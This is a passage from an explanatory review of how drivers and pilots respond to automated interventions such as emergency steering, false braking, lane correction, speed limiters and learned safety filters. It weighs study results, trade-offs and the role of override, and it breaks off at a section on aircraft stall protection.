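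Stronger interventions had another drawback in both experiments. Purucker and colleagues found that higher torque and longer interventions led to more overshoots, where the steering goes too far. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' strong coupled group, a few cars ran beyond the edge of the road while avoiding a real obstacle. Those drivers may have fought the wheel at first and then given way when they saw the obstacle. If so, they, not the system, let go while the stiff spring was pulling close to its hardest. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation and did not measure the drivers' muscle force.

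In the failure-to-act trials, the danger was instead that drivers would stop steering for themselves. The automation never switched on in these trials, so the groups differed only in what they had experienced before. Collisions were more common in the groups whose earlier interventions had left drivers less to do, rising from two of eight to four of eight to six of eight. Drivers in the decoupled group said they had relied on the automation, and they reacted late or not at all. The pattern is plausible, but with eight drivers per group it was not statistically significant (p = 0.147).

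In these trials, drivers from the weak-system group hit 2 of 8 obstacles (25%) without any help, compared with 29 of 128 (23%) with it, so the weak automation may have added very little. Eight trials are too few to be sure, and by then the drivers had practised on ten obstacles, counting the two training drives. No group drove without automation from the start, so the benefit of weak automated steering over none remains unknown.

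Decoupling caused less trouble at the end of the manoeuvre than designers had feared. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' study, drivers in all three groups took about equally long to take back control once the car had returned to its lane. But they only had to press a button while the car was driving straight, which is much easier than taking over mid-swerve. Hesse and colleagues also found that drivers easily handled the end of a justified swerve.

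### How many false activations are too many

Whether strong steering is safer than weak steering depends on how often the system is wrong. Let *q* be the share of activations that are false, and suppose that all collisions are equally bad. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results then give these expected numbers of collisions per activation:

Weak coupled steering: 0.227(1 − *q*) + 0.375*q*

Strong coupled steering: 0.047(1 − *q*) + 0.875*q*

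If every activation is justified (*q* = 0), strong steering leads to far fewer collisions than weak steering. But each false activation does more harm when steering is strong. The two perform equally well when 0.180(1 − *q*) = 0.5*q*, or *q* ≈ 0.26, so strong steering is better as long as there are at least three justified activations for each false one.

For decoupled steering, the expected number of collisions per activation is *q*, because it had no collisions in justified interventions and one in every false activation. Decoupled steering is the best of the three up to a *q* of about 0.27, and weak steering is best above that. On these figures, strong coupled steering is never the best choice, although the three are almost equal when *q* is near 0.27. At a *q* of 0.05, 100 activations would lead to about 23 collisions with weak steering, 9 with strong steering and 5 with decoupled steering.

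Because real emergencies are rare, even a system that seldom makes mistakes can reach the 26% break-even point. If a car needed to swerve once every 200,000 kilometres (an invented figure), one false swerve every 600,000 kilometres would make a quarter of its swerves false.

The break-even point of 0.26 is also very uncertain, because it rests on eight false activations per group. It would be 0.42 if one more driver had crashed in the weak group and one fewer in the strong group, and 0.19 if the reverse had happened.

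The break-even point depends just as much on the assumptions about harm. Bhardwaj and colleagues staged every false activation against oncoming traffic. If only one false swerve in ten met an oncoming car and the others did no harm, the break-even point would rise to about 0.78. But a head-on collision is usually worse than hitting a deer, and if each collision in a false activation counted as three, the point would fall to about 0.11. The drivers were all between 20 and 30, and older or weaker drivers might find a stiff wheel even harder to overcome. They also sat in a simulator that did not move, and they could not brake. The formula also leaves out failures to act, which would count against strong and decoupled steering if the reliance seen in those trials is real.

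A carmaker therefore cannot use the calculation to choose which steering wheel design to build. The calculation does show that a driver's ability to override is most useful when the system is often wrong, and that changing the system's sensors could reverse the ranking of the designs even if drivers behaved the same way.

### Tying authority to the system's confidence

To avoid the trade-off, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that the system hold the wheel stiffly when it has high confidence that the danger is real, and loosely otherwise. They did not test this, but we can estimate its possible effect from their collision rates.

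If 20 of 100 activations were false, weak steering throughout would lead to about 26 collisions and strong steering to about 21. The system could instead steer strongly only when its confidence was high. If it had high confidence in 90% of the justified cases and 20% of the false ones, it would steer strongly in 72 justified and 4 false cases and weakly in the other 24, which would lead to about 15 collisions. Steering strongly in every justified case and weakly in every false one would reduce that to about 11. But if the system also had high confidence in 90% of the false cases, there would be about 22 collisions, slightly more than with strong steering throughout.

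The benefit therefore depends on whether the system's confidence drops when it is wrong. If the software classifies a shadow as a pedestrian with near certainty, the wheel will be stiffest when the driver most needs to override it. Earlier work that Bhardwaj and colleagues cite ties a system's authority to the time left before the car crosses a line. That could help with lane keeping, where the line is certainly there, but the time left doesn't distinguish a phantom obstacle one second ahead from a real one.

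The estimate also assumes that drivers would respond to each stiffness as they did in the experiment, where each driver experienced only one. If the wheel is sometimes soft and sometimes stiff, drivers have less chance to learn how hard they need to pull. But a soft pull might alert them that the system's confidence is low.

Tests of this idea on people appear to be scarce. The closest recent experiment is *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), in which people wearing a virtual-reality headset overtook other cars on a simulated two-way road, using an automated system that either steered together with them or traded control with them. The balance of authority depended on the driver's torque, not on how certain the system was. If that torque stayed below a threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually increased its own torque until it regained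 full authority or the driver stepped in. This rule may suit overtaking, which the driver plans, but waiting one second would use up most of the time available for an emergency swerve.

Other researchers have asked whether drivers should be able to intervene at all. The SAE taxonomy, a widely used classification of driving automation, allows designers of highly automated cars to block a takeover if this reduces the risk of a crash. Karakaya's (2024) dissertation, *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, includes four studies, one of which examined whether allowing or blocking drivers' interventions lowers the risk of collision while an automated car brings itself to a safe state. Across the four studies, drivers intervened mainly because they would have preferred a different manoeuvre. Karakaya found that targeted measures could reduce the risk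 in some circumstances, for instance by helping drivers base their decisions on the traffic in neighbouring lanes. Neither blocking interventions nor helping drivers decide depends on the system's confidence, and a driver with one second left would hardly have time to use such help.

A proper test of confidence-dependent steering would need a system that detects obstacles itself and can make mistakes. On Hesse and colleagues' test track, the car computed its swerve from a digital map containing a virtual obstacle, and Bhardwaj and colleagues' automation followed a path the researchers had prepared. Neither system detected anything, so neither had a level of confidence that could vary. The test would also have to expose drivers to a mistaken swerve that the system makes with high confidence, because the proposal is most likely to fail in that case.

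## False braking, lane correction and speed limiting

When a system mistakenly made an emergency swerve at 100 km/h, drivers had less than half a second to keep the car in its lane. They have several seconds to respond to mistaken braking, and most lane corrections and speed limiters are weak enough to resist. Yet many drivers let false braking continue even though they could cancel it. Others later leave the system off.

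### Braking that drivers could have cancelled

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) put 32 people in a simulated car that steered and controlled its speed while they supervised. On a country road, a car ahead moved into a left-turn lane and slowed down. The emergency braking system wrongly identified that car as an obstacle in the simulated car's path, displayed a collision warning, sounded a tone and braked. A truck was following, so stopping risked a rear-end collision. Drivers could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

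Seven drivers pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Nine put a foot on it but did not press it, seven pressed the brake, and nine did not move their right foot.

Lack of time doesn't explain this. The car braked at about 5 m/s², so it would take roughly 5.6 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. The seven drivers who overrode the system took an average of 0.82 seconds to start moving their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the accelerator. By then the car would have slowed to about 66 km/h. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake normally takes between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds, but five of the seven hesitated, and in extreme cases the foot went back and forth between the pedals.

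The same people reacted much faster to another fault, in which the car drifted across the centre line in a bend. All 31 drivers who were using the automation steered back, and their hands began to move after an average of 0.37 seconds, although 29 of them had not been holding the wheel. Drivers have years of practice at steering back into their lane, but probably none at accelerating while a display warns of a collision.

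Half of the participants had read an information sheet, based on the Volkswagen and Tesla manuals, that explained how to override the braking. Two of these 16 overrode it, compared with five of the 16 who had not read the sheet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Paula and colleagues conclude that drivers in such a situation react by reflex and do not remember what they have read. But they gave the sheet only to people who already had experience with driver assistance. That experience may have made them more willing to trust the braking, which could have hidden a benefit of the sheet.

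A driver can use a documented, working override only if they realise within a few seconds that the braking is a mistake and are willing to accelerate despite the warning. Paula and colleagues describe the other 25 drivers as unable to override the system, but some may have chosen not to. Someone who doesn't know what the car has detected has a good reason to let it brake. The same reluctance presumably stops drivers from cancelling justified braking, although the experiment didn't include any justified braking for comparison.

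The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on the driver to keep false braking harmless. Courts generally hold drivers responsible for controlling the car, and experts who reconstruct crashes use reaction times measured in manual driving. Paula and colleagues want courts and these experts to consider how people react to a malfunction. They also suggest, but did not test, practising the override in driving lessons, which 27 of the 32 participants favoured, or requiring drivers to watch a video before first activating the system.

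### Staying away after a bad experience

Drivers who do not stop a false activation can avoid another by leaving the system off. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which steer, accelerate and brake under the driver's supervision. One user said the car suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour (129 to 64 km/h) on an interstate in perfect weather, and did not use the system for about a month afterwards. Another, whose car had braked hard on an empty desert road, felt the need to be ready for sudden braking at any moment.

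Nordhoff did not check these self-reports against data from the cars. Key words for harsh braking and for disengaging the system occurred close together 25 times in the interviews, but that is not a count of drivers. Nordhoff also recruited through social media and Tesla forums, where people who have permanently stopped using the system are probably scarce. The interviews therefore show that some drivers avoid the system after harsh braking, but not how many.

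One driver tried each software update on the same stretches of road, stopped using the system if it did something really bad a few times, and tried again after the next update. This makes sense because Tesla uses learned AI to interpret camera images, and an update may change the errors it makes.

How much safety is lost depends on what the driver switches off. A driver who stops using Autopilot goes back to driving manually but does not thereby lose emergency braking. Nordhoff's interviews concern the driving system and don't establish whether anyone also disabled emergency braking.

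### What makes a lane correction unpleasant

Lane support systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane or steer the car back into it. ANCAP, which rates new cars for safety in Australia, has received complaints that these systems put people in danger, take over the steering or react too strongly. Many of the drivers who complained said they had switched the system off. In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues from ANCAP and its European counterpart, Euro NCAP, analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles to look for measurable properties that might explain the complaints.

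Fast steering was associated with a poor experience mainly when the wheel also turned a long way. A large but slow movement gives the driver a greater sense of control, and a small, quick one is barely noticeable, so some carmakers use it as a warning. Sideways acceleration was a less reliable sign of a poor experience, partly because people expect more of it in a sports car than in a van. Total acceleration differed most clearly between cars that steer back and cars that brake the wheels on one side, because braking also slows the car.

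Testers measured the force needed to override a correction by having a robot steer each car across a lane marking while the system tried to steer it back. Some of the cars that had drawn complaints required more than 3.5 newton-metres, the most that ANCAP's rating accepts. That limit is about a third of the peak torque in Hesse and colleagues' emergency steering system, so drivers may resent a force that they can easily overcome. But a system that yields too easily can be disengaged by accident. One of Nordhoff's interviewees said that if FSD Beta jerks the wheel, a driver who is merely holding it will disengage the system.

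Drivers also have reason to object to what some cars do after a correction. Their lane-keeping systems left the wheels turned once the car was back in its lane, so it headed for the opposite edge, sometimes moving sideways too fast for the system to handle. A driver who pulls against such a correction may be right to do so even if the car was leaving its lane. Other systems brought the car back slowly or straightened it in stages.

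Deylen and colleagues linked track measurements to complaints, but did not have drivers rate the cars or count how many switched the system off. Cars with harsh corrections may also make more unnecessary ones, and the tests can't show which annoys drivers more. The researchers drove through S-bends to reproduce complaints about needless corrections on winding roads, but could not separate the system's steering from the driver's. They found that one car repeatedly reacted to seams in the tarmac. Softer corrections would make this mistake less unpleasant, but would not stop the car from steering unnecessarily.

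Safety ratings may have contributed to the problem. Euro NCAP's secretary-general, Michiel van Ratingen, told journalists that many carmakers had treated its emergency tests as a blueprint for the whole system (Newton, 2023, *"Rotten apple" car brands blamed for poor lane keeping systems*). He said lane departure warning was among the more annoying systems, that people switched it off and that it could be dangerous. A test that rewards only successful emergency corrections gives carmakers little incentive to avoid unnecessary ones. Euro NCAP and ANCAP therefore planned to add tests on real roads from 2024.

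### How many drivers leave the systems on

The best figures on whether drivers switch these systems off come from cars that owners brought to dealerships for service. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checked more than 2,000 cars near Washington, DC, in 2023, looking at systems that keep their last setting when the car is restarted. Automatic emergency braking was on in 93% of cars. Lane departure systems were on in 87%, with rates from 56% to 99% across manufacturers.

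Fewer drivers switch off lane systems than in the past. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) compares the 87% of cars with the system on with 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. In that earlier study, the share ranged from 21% to 77% between manufacturers, according to slides by Wakeman (2025). IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an even earlier study, in which only a third of the cars had lane departure warning on.

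The 87% includes the 11% of cars in which the driver had left on only the warning. The steering function was on in 76%, so almost one car in four would not have corrected a drift out of the lane.

Carmakers changed these systems between the two later studies. Most older systems could only warn, while almost all newer ones could also steer. Several manufacturers now use seat or steering wheel vibrations instead of beeps, or let the driver choose. Many also moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. Systems with a menu setting were more likely to be on, so some drivers may still dislike the system but not bother to look for the switch. Cox, quoted by IIHS, credits both changes, describing the feature as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying".

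Speed warnings suggest that a weak intervention can annoy people more than a strong one. A visual warning was on in 71% of the cars, but an audible warning was on in only 14% of the cars that had one. Far fewer drivers had the audible warning on than had automatic steering, even though a sound doesn't control the car. Some drivers whose audible warning was off may never have switched it off themselves, because IIHS recommends that carmakers deliver cars with speed warnings enabled, which suggests that not all do. Settings recorded at a dealership don't show who chose them or why.

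### Speed limiters and how often drivers release them

Intelligent speed assistance uses a camera, a map or both to identify the local speed limit. It can warn a driver who exceeds the limit or stop the car from going faster. A French field trial called LAVIA compared these options around Versailles, mostly in 2005. About a hundred volunteers each used a test car in place of their own for eight weeks. They drove for two weeks each with no assistance, a warning, a limiter they could switch off and a limiter that was always on.

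With either limiter, even the always-on one, drivers could exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator hard, an action called kick-down. The results come from *Carnet de route du LAVIA*, the project's own account, in which Lassarre and Romon analyse the driving data and Pianelli and Saad analyse the questionnaires.

| | Warning | Limiter with off switch | Always-on limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share of time above the limit | 1.7 percentage points | About 4 points | About 4 points |
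| Fall in average excess speed | 0.8 km/h | 2 km/h | 1.4 km/h |
| Time with the limiter switched off | n/a | 6.8% | Not possible |
| Time in kick-down | n/a | 3.9% | 5.3% |
| Kick-downs per hour | n/a | 5 | 6.7 |
| Would certainly accept it in their own car | 70% | 45% | 38% |
| Would refuse it | 6% | 11% | 26% |

Drivers differed widely in how often they overrode the limiter. When an off switch was available, 47% of drivers had the limiter off for less than 1% of the time, while 5% had it off for more than 30%. About half of the switch-offs lasted until the end of the trip, and the others lasted a median of 32 seconds. Fewer than 15% of drivers used kick-down freely with both limiters. Lassarre and Romon think the other drivers' use of it depended more on particular driving or traffic conditions.

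Removing the off switch did not reduce speeding further. Drivers spent more time in kick-down, but the increase was smaller than the time they had previously spent with the limiter off. They had mostly switched it off in towns, and drivers in slow traffic can't speed much even without a limiter. Kick-down use may also have kept growing after the trial. Among drivers who hardly ever used the off switch, the share of time in kick-down rose from 4.2% to 6.1% over the four weeks with a limiter.

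The limiter's advantage over a warning depended on the road. In LAVIA data charted by Carsten (2017), drivers exceeded a 50 km/h limit 12.9% of the time without assistance, 12.5% with a warning and 10.5% with the limiter that had an off switch. For a 90 km/h limit, the figures were 19.9%, 15.7% and 12.7%. The warning had little effect on 50 km/h roads but achieved more than half of the limiter's reduction on 90 km/h roads.

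Some overrides were probably reasonable. For 6.2% of the time in the test area, the system could not match the car's position to a road. It often chose the wrong road afterwards, and therefore the wrong speed limit. Three-quarters of drivers thought the warning always showed the correct limit, but only 48% thought the always-on limiter did. Pianelli and Saad suggest that drivers noticed errors more when the system acted on them. Drivers also found it harder to merge and overtake with a limiter and felt pressure from drivers behind them.

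A Dutch trial in 2011 examined whether speed limiters could serve as a penalty for drivers with a record of serious speeding. ERTICO's *Technolution develops Speed Monitor and Speed Lock* describes two modes. Speed Lock held the car to the limit, while Speed Monitor displayed the limit and activated Speed Lock if the driver repeatedly broke it. According to the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, the limiter reduced speeding somewhat more than the advisory version, but the offenders regularly bypassed it with a panic button. Both effects disappeared once the system was off. Neither this trial nor LAVIA tested a limiter without a release, so neither shows what drivers would do if they couldn't override it.

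A speed limiter that drivers can override does not necessarily make them feel that they have lost control. ISA-UK's *Overall Field Trial Results* covers 79 drivers in four British trials of such a limiter. ISA-UK's *Results of Field Trial 3* reports little change in drivers' sense of control, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Drivers reported speeding less while they had the limiter. After its removal they reported speeding more, but still less than before the trial except on motorways. If they had felt that the limiter threatened their freedom, reactance might have led them to speed more after its removal.

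Employers can decide for their drivers whether to use a speed limiter. In a New York City trial, the department DCAS put active limiters in about 500 of its vehicles from 2022 (NYC DCAS, 2024). ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* reports large reductions in speeding, even among 158 vehicles associated with high-risk driving, and a 62% drop in speeding incidents in a London fleet of 360. ETSC campaigns for road safety, but *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) also found that most of the 13 fleets it studied considered limiters effective against speeding. These results are a poor guide to private motorists, who can decide for themselves whether to keep a limiter.

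### Whether gentler systems leave more danger uncorrected

A gentler system prevents more harm only if enough additional drivers use it to make up for its weaker effect. Using the LAVIA results, multiplying the share of drivers who would certainly accept each system by its reduction in speeding time gives rough estimates of 1.2 percentage points for the warning (0.70 × 1.7), 1.8 for the limiter with an off switch (0.45 × 4) and 1.5 for the always-on limiter (0.38 × 4). If undecided drivers also accepted the systems, the figures would be 1.6, 3.6 and 3.0 respectively.

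On this estimate, replacing a limiter with a warning leaves more speeding uncorrected, even though more people would accept the warning. Giving the limiter an off switch increases uncorrected speeding little, if at all. *LAVIA* (2007), which projects injuries from speeds in the trial, also favours the limiter that drivers could switch off, but it is not independent evidence.

The estimate relies on what volunteers said they would accept, and the people most willing to have a limiter may be those who speed least. That would reduce the benefit of all three systems, though probably not equally. Like the French volunteers, the 286 California drivers in a survey reported by Smart Cities Dive were less willing to accept systems that gave them less control.

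The dealership figures suggest how much less effective a gentler lane-correction system could be and still prevent as many lane departures. If drivers leave one system on in 99% of cars and another in 56%, the first prevents at least as many departures as long as it is at least 57% as effective as the second. These are the highest and lowest rates among manufacturers, whose customers and menus also differ, so gentler steering alone would probably not raise use that much. Carmakers could also remove some causes of complaint without weakening the correction, for instance by straightening the car before it heads for the opposite edge of the lane.

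Making emergency braking gentler so that more drivers use it has much less to gain, because drivers already leave it on in 93% of cars. Even if everyone else then used it, it would prevent fewer crashes overall if it lost more than 7% of its effectiveness. Reducing false activations would be a better way to persuade the remaining drivers, and it would also help the many who, like most of Paula and colleagues' participants, don't press the accelerator when the car brakes by mistake.

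## Learned safety filters that alter a driver's command

A safety filter extends the idea of a speed limiter from the accelerator to every command that would lead to an unsafe state, including steering and braking. As with decoupled steering, the driver can't block it by gripping the wheel firmly, because the filter changes the command before it reaches the machine.

Engineers can base a filter on a map and equations of motion, or train a neural network to predict danger. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a learned filter on drivers in a racing simulator. The experiment shows how drivers felt about small and abrupt corrections, but not whether they resisted them.

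### How the filter chooses a command

Many times a second, the filter reads the driver's command and predicts what would happen if the car carried it out. If the car would still have enough room to avoid every danger, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it looks for the most similar command that is safe enough and sends that one instead. In symbols, it chooses the command *u* that solves this problem:

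minimise ‖*u* − *d*‖² subject to *Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ *γV*(*x*)

- *d* is the driver's command, made up of steering, throttle and brake.
- *u* is the command that the car receives.
- ‖*u* − *d*‖² is the size of the change: the squared differences in steering, throttle and brake, added together.
- *x* is the state of the car and its surroundings, such as its speed and its distance from the edge of the track.
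- *V*(*x*) is the smallest safety margin the car will have from now on if it drives as safely as possible. In the racing study, the margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever was smaller. A negative margin means that the car has left the track or hit another car.
- *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the same quantity if the car first carries out *u* and only then drives as safely as possible.
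- *γ* (gamma) is a number from 0 to just under 1 that sets how much of *V* must remain after each step.

*V* is the highest value of *Q* in a given state. As long as *V* is not negative, the safest available command meets the condition, so the filter always has a command to send. Engineers call a function that limits the loss of safety in this way a control barrier function.

### Braking at the last moment or slightly earlier

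A simpler design uses *V* as a switch. While *V* is above zero, the system carries out the driver's command unchanged. When *V* reaches zero, the system replaces it with the safest command available. Oh and colleagues call this a last-resort filter. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on both designs, gives automatic ground-collision avoidance in aircraft as an example of switching.

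In an invented example, a car is approaching a wall at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the driver isn't braking. Full braking slows the car at 10 m/s², so it needs 20 metres to stop. If the wall is 28 metres away, the car could stop with 8 metres to spare, so *V* is 8. Both filters check the command every tenth of a second, and the car travels 2 metres between checks.

The last-resort filter does nothing while *V* falls to 6, 4 and 2. When *V* reaches 0, it brakes at the full 10 m/s².

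The gradual filter, with a *γ* of 0.7, requires at least 70% of *V* to remain after each step. At 8 metres, another step without braking would leave 6, which is more than the required 5.6, so the command passes. At 6 metres, the next step would leave 4, which is less than the required 4.2, so the filter brakes at about 1 m/s². It brakes at 3.6 and 5.4 m/s² in the next two steps, and reaches 6.7 m/s² by the time the last-resort filter would start braking.

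If the driver had already been braking at 0.4 m/s² when 6 metres remained, the gradual filter would have added only 0.6 m/s². A driver braking at 2 m/s² would have noticed nothing. But the gradual filter starts only 0.3 seconds before the other filter, and its corrections soon stop being small if the driver doesn't respond.

A higher *γ* makes the filter act earlier. Oh and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.9 with a computer driver. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more. They chose 0.7, partly because it had felt right when they drove with it themselves.

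### A learned filter in a racing simulator

For a car and a wall, *V* takes one line of arithmetic. For a racing car at the limit of its grip, with other cars nearby, Oh and colleagues had a neural network learn *Q* by trial and error in the simulator Assetto Corsa. The training relied on the following relation:

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = min{*g*(*x*), *V*(*x*′)}

Here *g*(*x*) is the safety margin now, and *x*′ is the state one step later. If the car crashes, the negative margin lowers the value of the state just before the crash, then the values of earlier states. After enough attempts, the network gives a low value to states where the car is still on the track but going too fast for the next corner. A second network learned the safest command in each state.

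The training took more than three weeks, all on the Silverstone circuit. A car that starts from rest is seldom in danger, so the researchers had another program bring it up to speed and then pushed it towards danger. Sometimes they held the throttle fully open where the car should have braked, because human drivers often brake too late.

The network's estimates were imperfect, and the filter was not safe enough when it searched all possible commands for the smallest acceptable change. The researchers therefore limited the search to 2,000 mixtures of the driver's command and the safest command. The filter then used the acceptable mixture closest to the driver's command.

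Eighty-three people then raced against a computer-controlled car. Each drove for five minutes without assistance, ten minutes in an assigned condition and five more minutes without assistance. For the ten-minute session, 29 people had the gradual filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had none. Participants knew only that they might receive AI assistance. Both filters used the same trained network to estimate danger, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they intervened.

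Drivers with the gradual filter almost never left the track or hit the other car. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not significant, and neither was any difference in failures between the two filters. The gradual filter intervened for more of the driving time than the last-resort filter (30.3% compared with 19.7%) but made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305 on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1.

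After each session, participants rated statements such as "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race." Drivers with the gradual filter reported significantly more control, a smoother drive and greater satisfaction than drivers with the last-resort filter. They were also significantly more satisfied than unassisted drivers. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, but these were not significantly higher than the ratings from drivers with the gradual filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that the gradual filter does not compromise agency or comfort, but with so few people in each group, they could have missed a modest loss. The smoothness ratings are also weak evidence of physical comfort, because the participants felt no motion.

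### Feeling in control and pushing back

The racing study measured agency as the difference between the driver's command and the command the car received. That difference grows if a driver fights the filter, but it grows just as much if the driver misses a braking point, so the study did not measure counteraction. Measuring counteraction would have required checking whether drivers steered or accelerated harder against a correction once it had begun.

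Other user studies suggest that people can accept a filter without feeling that they have lost control. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025), 66 people used a joystick to guide a simulated robot through a maze, with and without a filter. This filter was not learned, and it had an exact map. With the filter, nobody hit an obstacle, and participants agreed more strongly that the robot accurately followed their actions, even though the filter sometimes changed them. One possible reason for the higher ratings is that every collision without the filter sent the robot back to an earlier point. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026), people operating a robot in virtual reality reported less interference and more trust when they had assistance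 that included a safety filter than when they controlled the robot alone.

Small corrections probably give people less reason to resist, but these ratings are only indirect evidence for that. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) did measure disagreement between operators and a robot. Ordinary assistance did not noticeably reduce disagreement compared with no assistance, and in one scenario it did worse. Disagreement fell significantly when the researchers added a guidance field. They suggest that assistance without effective communication can make misunderstandings worse. Communication may also have helped in the racing study, where on-screen arrows showed drivers the direction and size of each correction. Both filter groups saw the arrows, so they can't explain why drivers preferred the gradual filter, but drivers might have liked it less without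 them.

### Driving without the filter afterwards

Oh and colleagues warn that long-term users of the filter may rely on it too much and fail to develop their own skills. Unassisted drivers' average lap times improved from session to session. Both filter groups were fastest while they had the filter and slowed down after losing it, ending slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, and ten minutes is too short to show the effects of months of use.

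In the maze study, people who started with the filter also took longer when they later steered without it. One participant described choosing shorter, more aggressive routes with the filter and moving more slowly without it. Slowing down is sensible after losing a safeguard, so the longer times don't prove that skills had suffered. The aggressive routes may matter more, because they leave less room to avoid an obstacle the filter misses.

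### When the filter is wrong

A driver also can't override a filter that wrongly predicts a danger. Suppose the wall in the braking example doesn't exist. With 6 metres supposedly left, the gradual filter brakes at 1 m/s² whether the driver coasts or presses the accelerator to the floor, because that is the closest the condition allows to either command. Within half a second it is braking hard. The gentle start may alert the driver to the mistake, but the driver can't correct it without an override such as a speed limiter's kick-down. Strong steering involves the same trade-off.

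Oh and colleagues staged no false activations, so the high ratings come from drivers whose filter was mostly right. Mistaken corrections might be harder to notice when they are small. The gradual filter also acts earlier and more often, so a faulty prediction has more chances to affect the drive.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when a person keeps pushing against a filter. The study used a rule-based filter to keep a remotely operated robot's tool at least 5 cm from the switch next to the one the operator had selected. With the filter alone, the tool would have stayed at that boundary for as long as the operator pushed, so the researchers added a second response. If the operator kept pushing, the arm withdrew and stayed paused until the operator recalibrated it and gave an explicit command to resume.

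In 12 trials on unpowered switches, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch. The tool never operated it, and the arm withdrew in 11 trials. In the remaining trial, the tool reached a position that the filter's geometry could not handle, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator requested a manual return.

The researchers also tested outdated maps in a simulation in which the robot had to press a button. The robot still pressed it after the panel had moved 30 mm, but not after the panel had turned 5 degrees. It touched nothing it shouldn't have in either case. A robot arm can stop and wait, so a faulty filter may just leave its job unfinished. A filter that fails by blocking commands is more dangerous in a car on a motorway, where stopping to wait isn't safe.

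### Limits that wrong assistance can move

Some designs filter the automation's command instead of the person's. If this takes control away from faulty automation, people could have less reason to resist. But it works only if the fault doesn't also affect the limits the filter enforces.

Suppose an autopilot may tilt an aircraft's nose at most 2 degrees from its current angle, and the system recalculates this limit every second. A faulty autopilot that pushes the nose down by 1 degree a second never breaks the limit, but after ten seconds the nose is 10 degrees too low. If the limit were instead measured from the angle the pilot would have held without help, the autopilot would have to stop after two seconds.

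*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) addresses a version of this problem in which the limits depend on the pilot's workload, calculated from how far and how fast the pilot moves the controls. In Uzun and Yildiz's earlier method, the permitted range of workload depended on the actual flight, which the automation had already influenced, so wrong assistance could shift the range and remain within it.

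The new method runs a model of the pilot and aircraft without assistance alongside the actual flight. This unassisted baseline sets the permitted workload range, and a further limit keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. The filter then makes the smallest change to the automation's command that stays within these limits. Turning the assistance off always satisfies them, so the pilot can always take sole control. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, had fixed authority, and the paper cites it as a case of repeated unwanted intervention based on faulty sensor data.

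Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 tracking a changing target pitch (the angle of its nose), with a mathematical model in place of a human pilot. The assistance was a copy of that model, and they then made the copy faulty in four ways. The table shows how much the tracking error, the gap between the target and actual pitch, changed compared with the modelled pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
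|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from faulty assistance, but also more than half of the benefit from good assistance. Uzun and Yildiz intended some of that loss, arguing that a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. With reversed assistance, the modelled pilot's workload differed from the unassisted level by up to 0.176 without the filter and up to 0.025 with it (in the paper's own units), so the pilot had much less to counteract.

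The filter raises average tracking error by 17.3 percentage points when the assistance works and lowers it by 50.8 when the assistance is reversed. As protection against reversed assistance, it would therefore lower average error overall only if the assistance were reversed more than about a quarter of the time. Real faults should be far rarer, so the case for the filter depends on preventing rare disasters.

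The simulation also gave the method an ideal baseline, since the pilot in the model was identical to the "real" one. A startled human pilot may not fly like the model, and the system would need to identify at every moment what the pilot was trying to do. The simulation also had no gusts, which would push a real aircraft away from the baseline. The filter could then restrict automation that was working correctly.

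## Aircraft: stall protection and collision-avoidance commands

Uzun and Yildiz simulated a pilot with equations, while real pilots have fought automatic nose-down commands in several fatal accidents. Some of those commands were right and others were wrong, but in each case the pilot felt the nose going down without having asked for it. These systems follow fixed rules and use no learned AI.

A wing produces lift as long as air flows smoothly over it. When an aircraft slows down, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to hold altitude, which increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow separates from the wing, which then loses much of its lift. This is a stall, and it can happen with the engines running normally. To recover, the pilot has to push the control column forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle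 of attack, but the aircraft loses height. A pilot who feels the aircraft sinking near the ground may want to pull back instead.

### A push that the pilot can overpower

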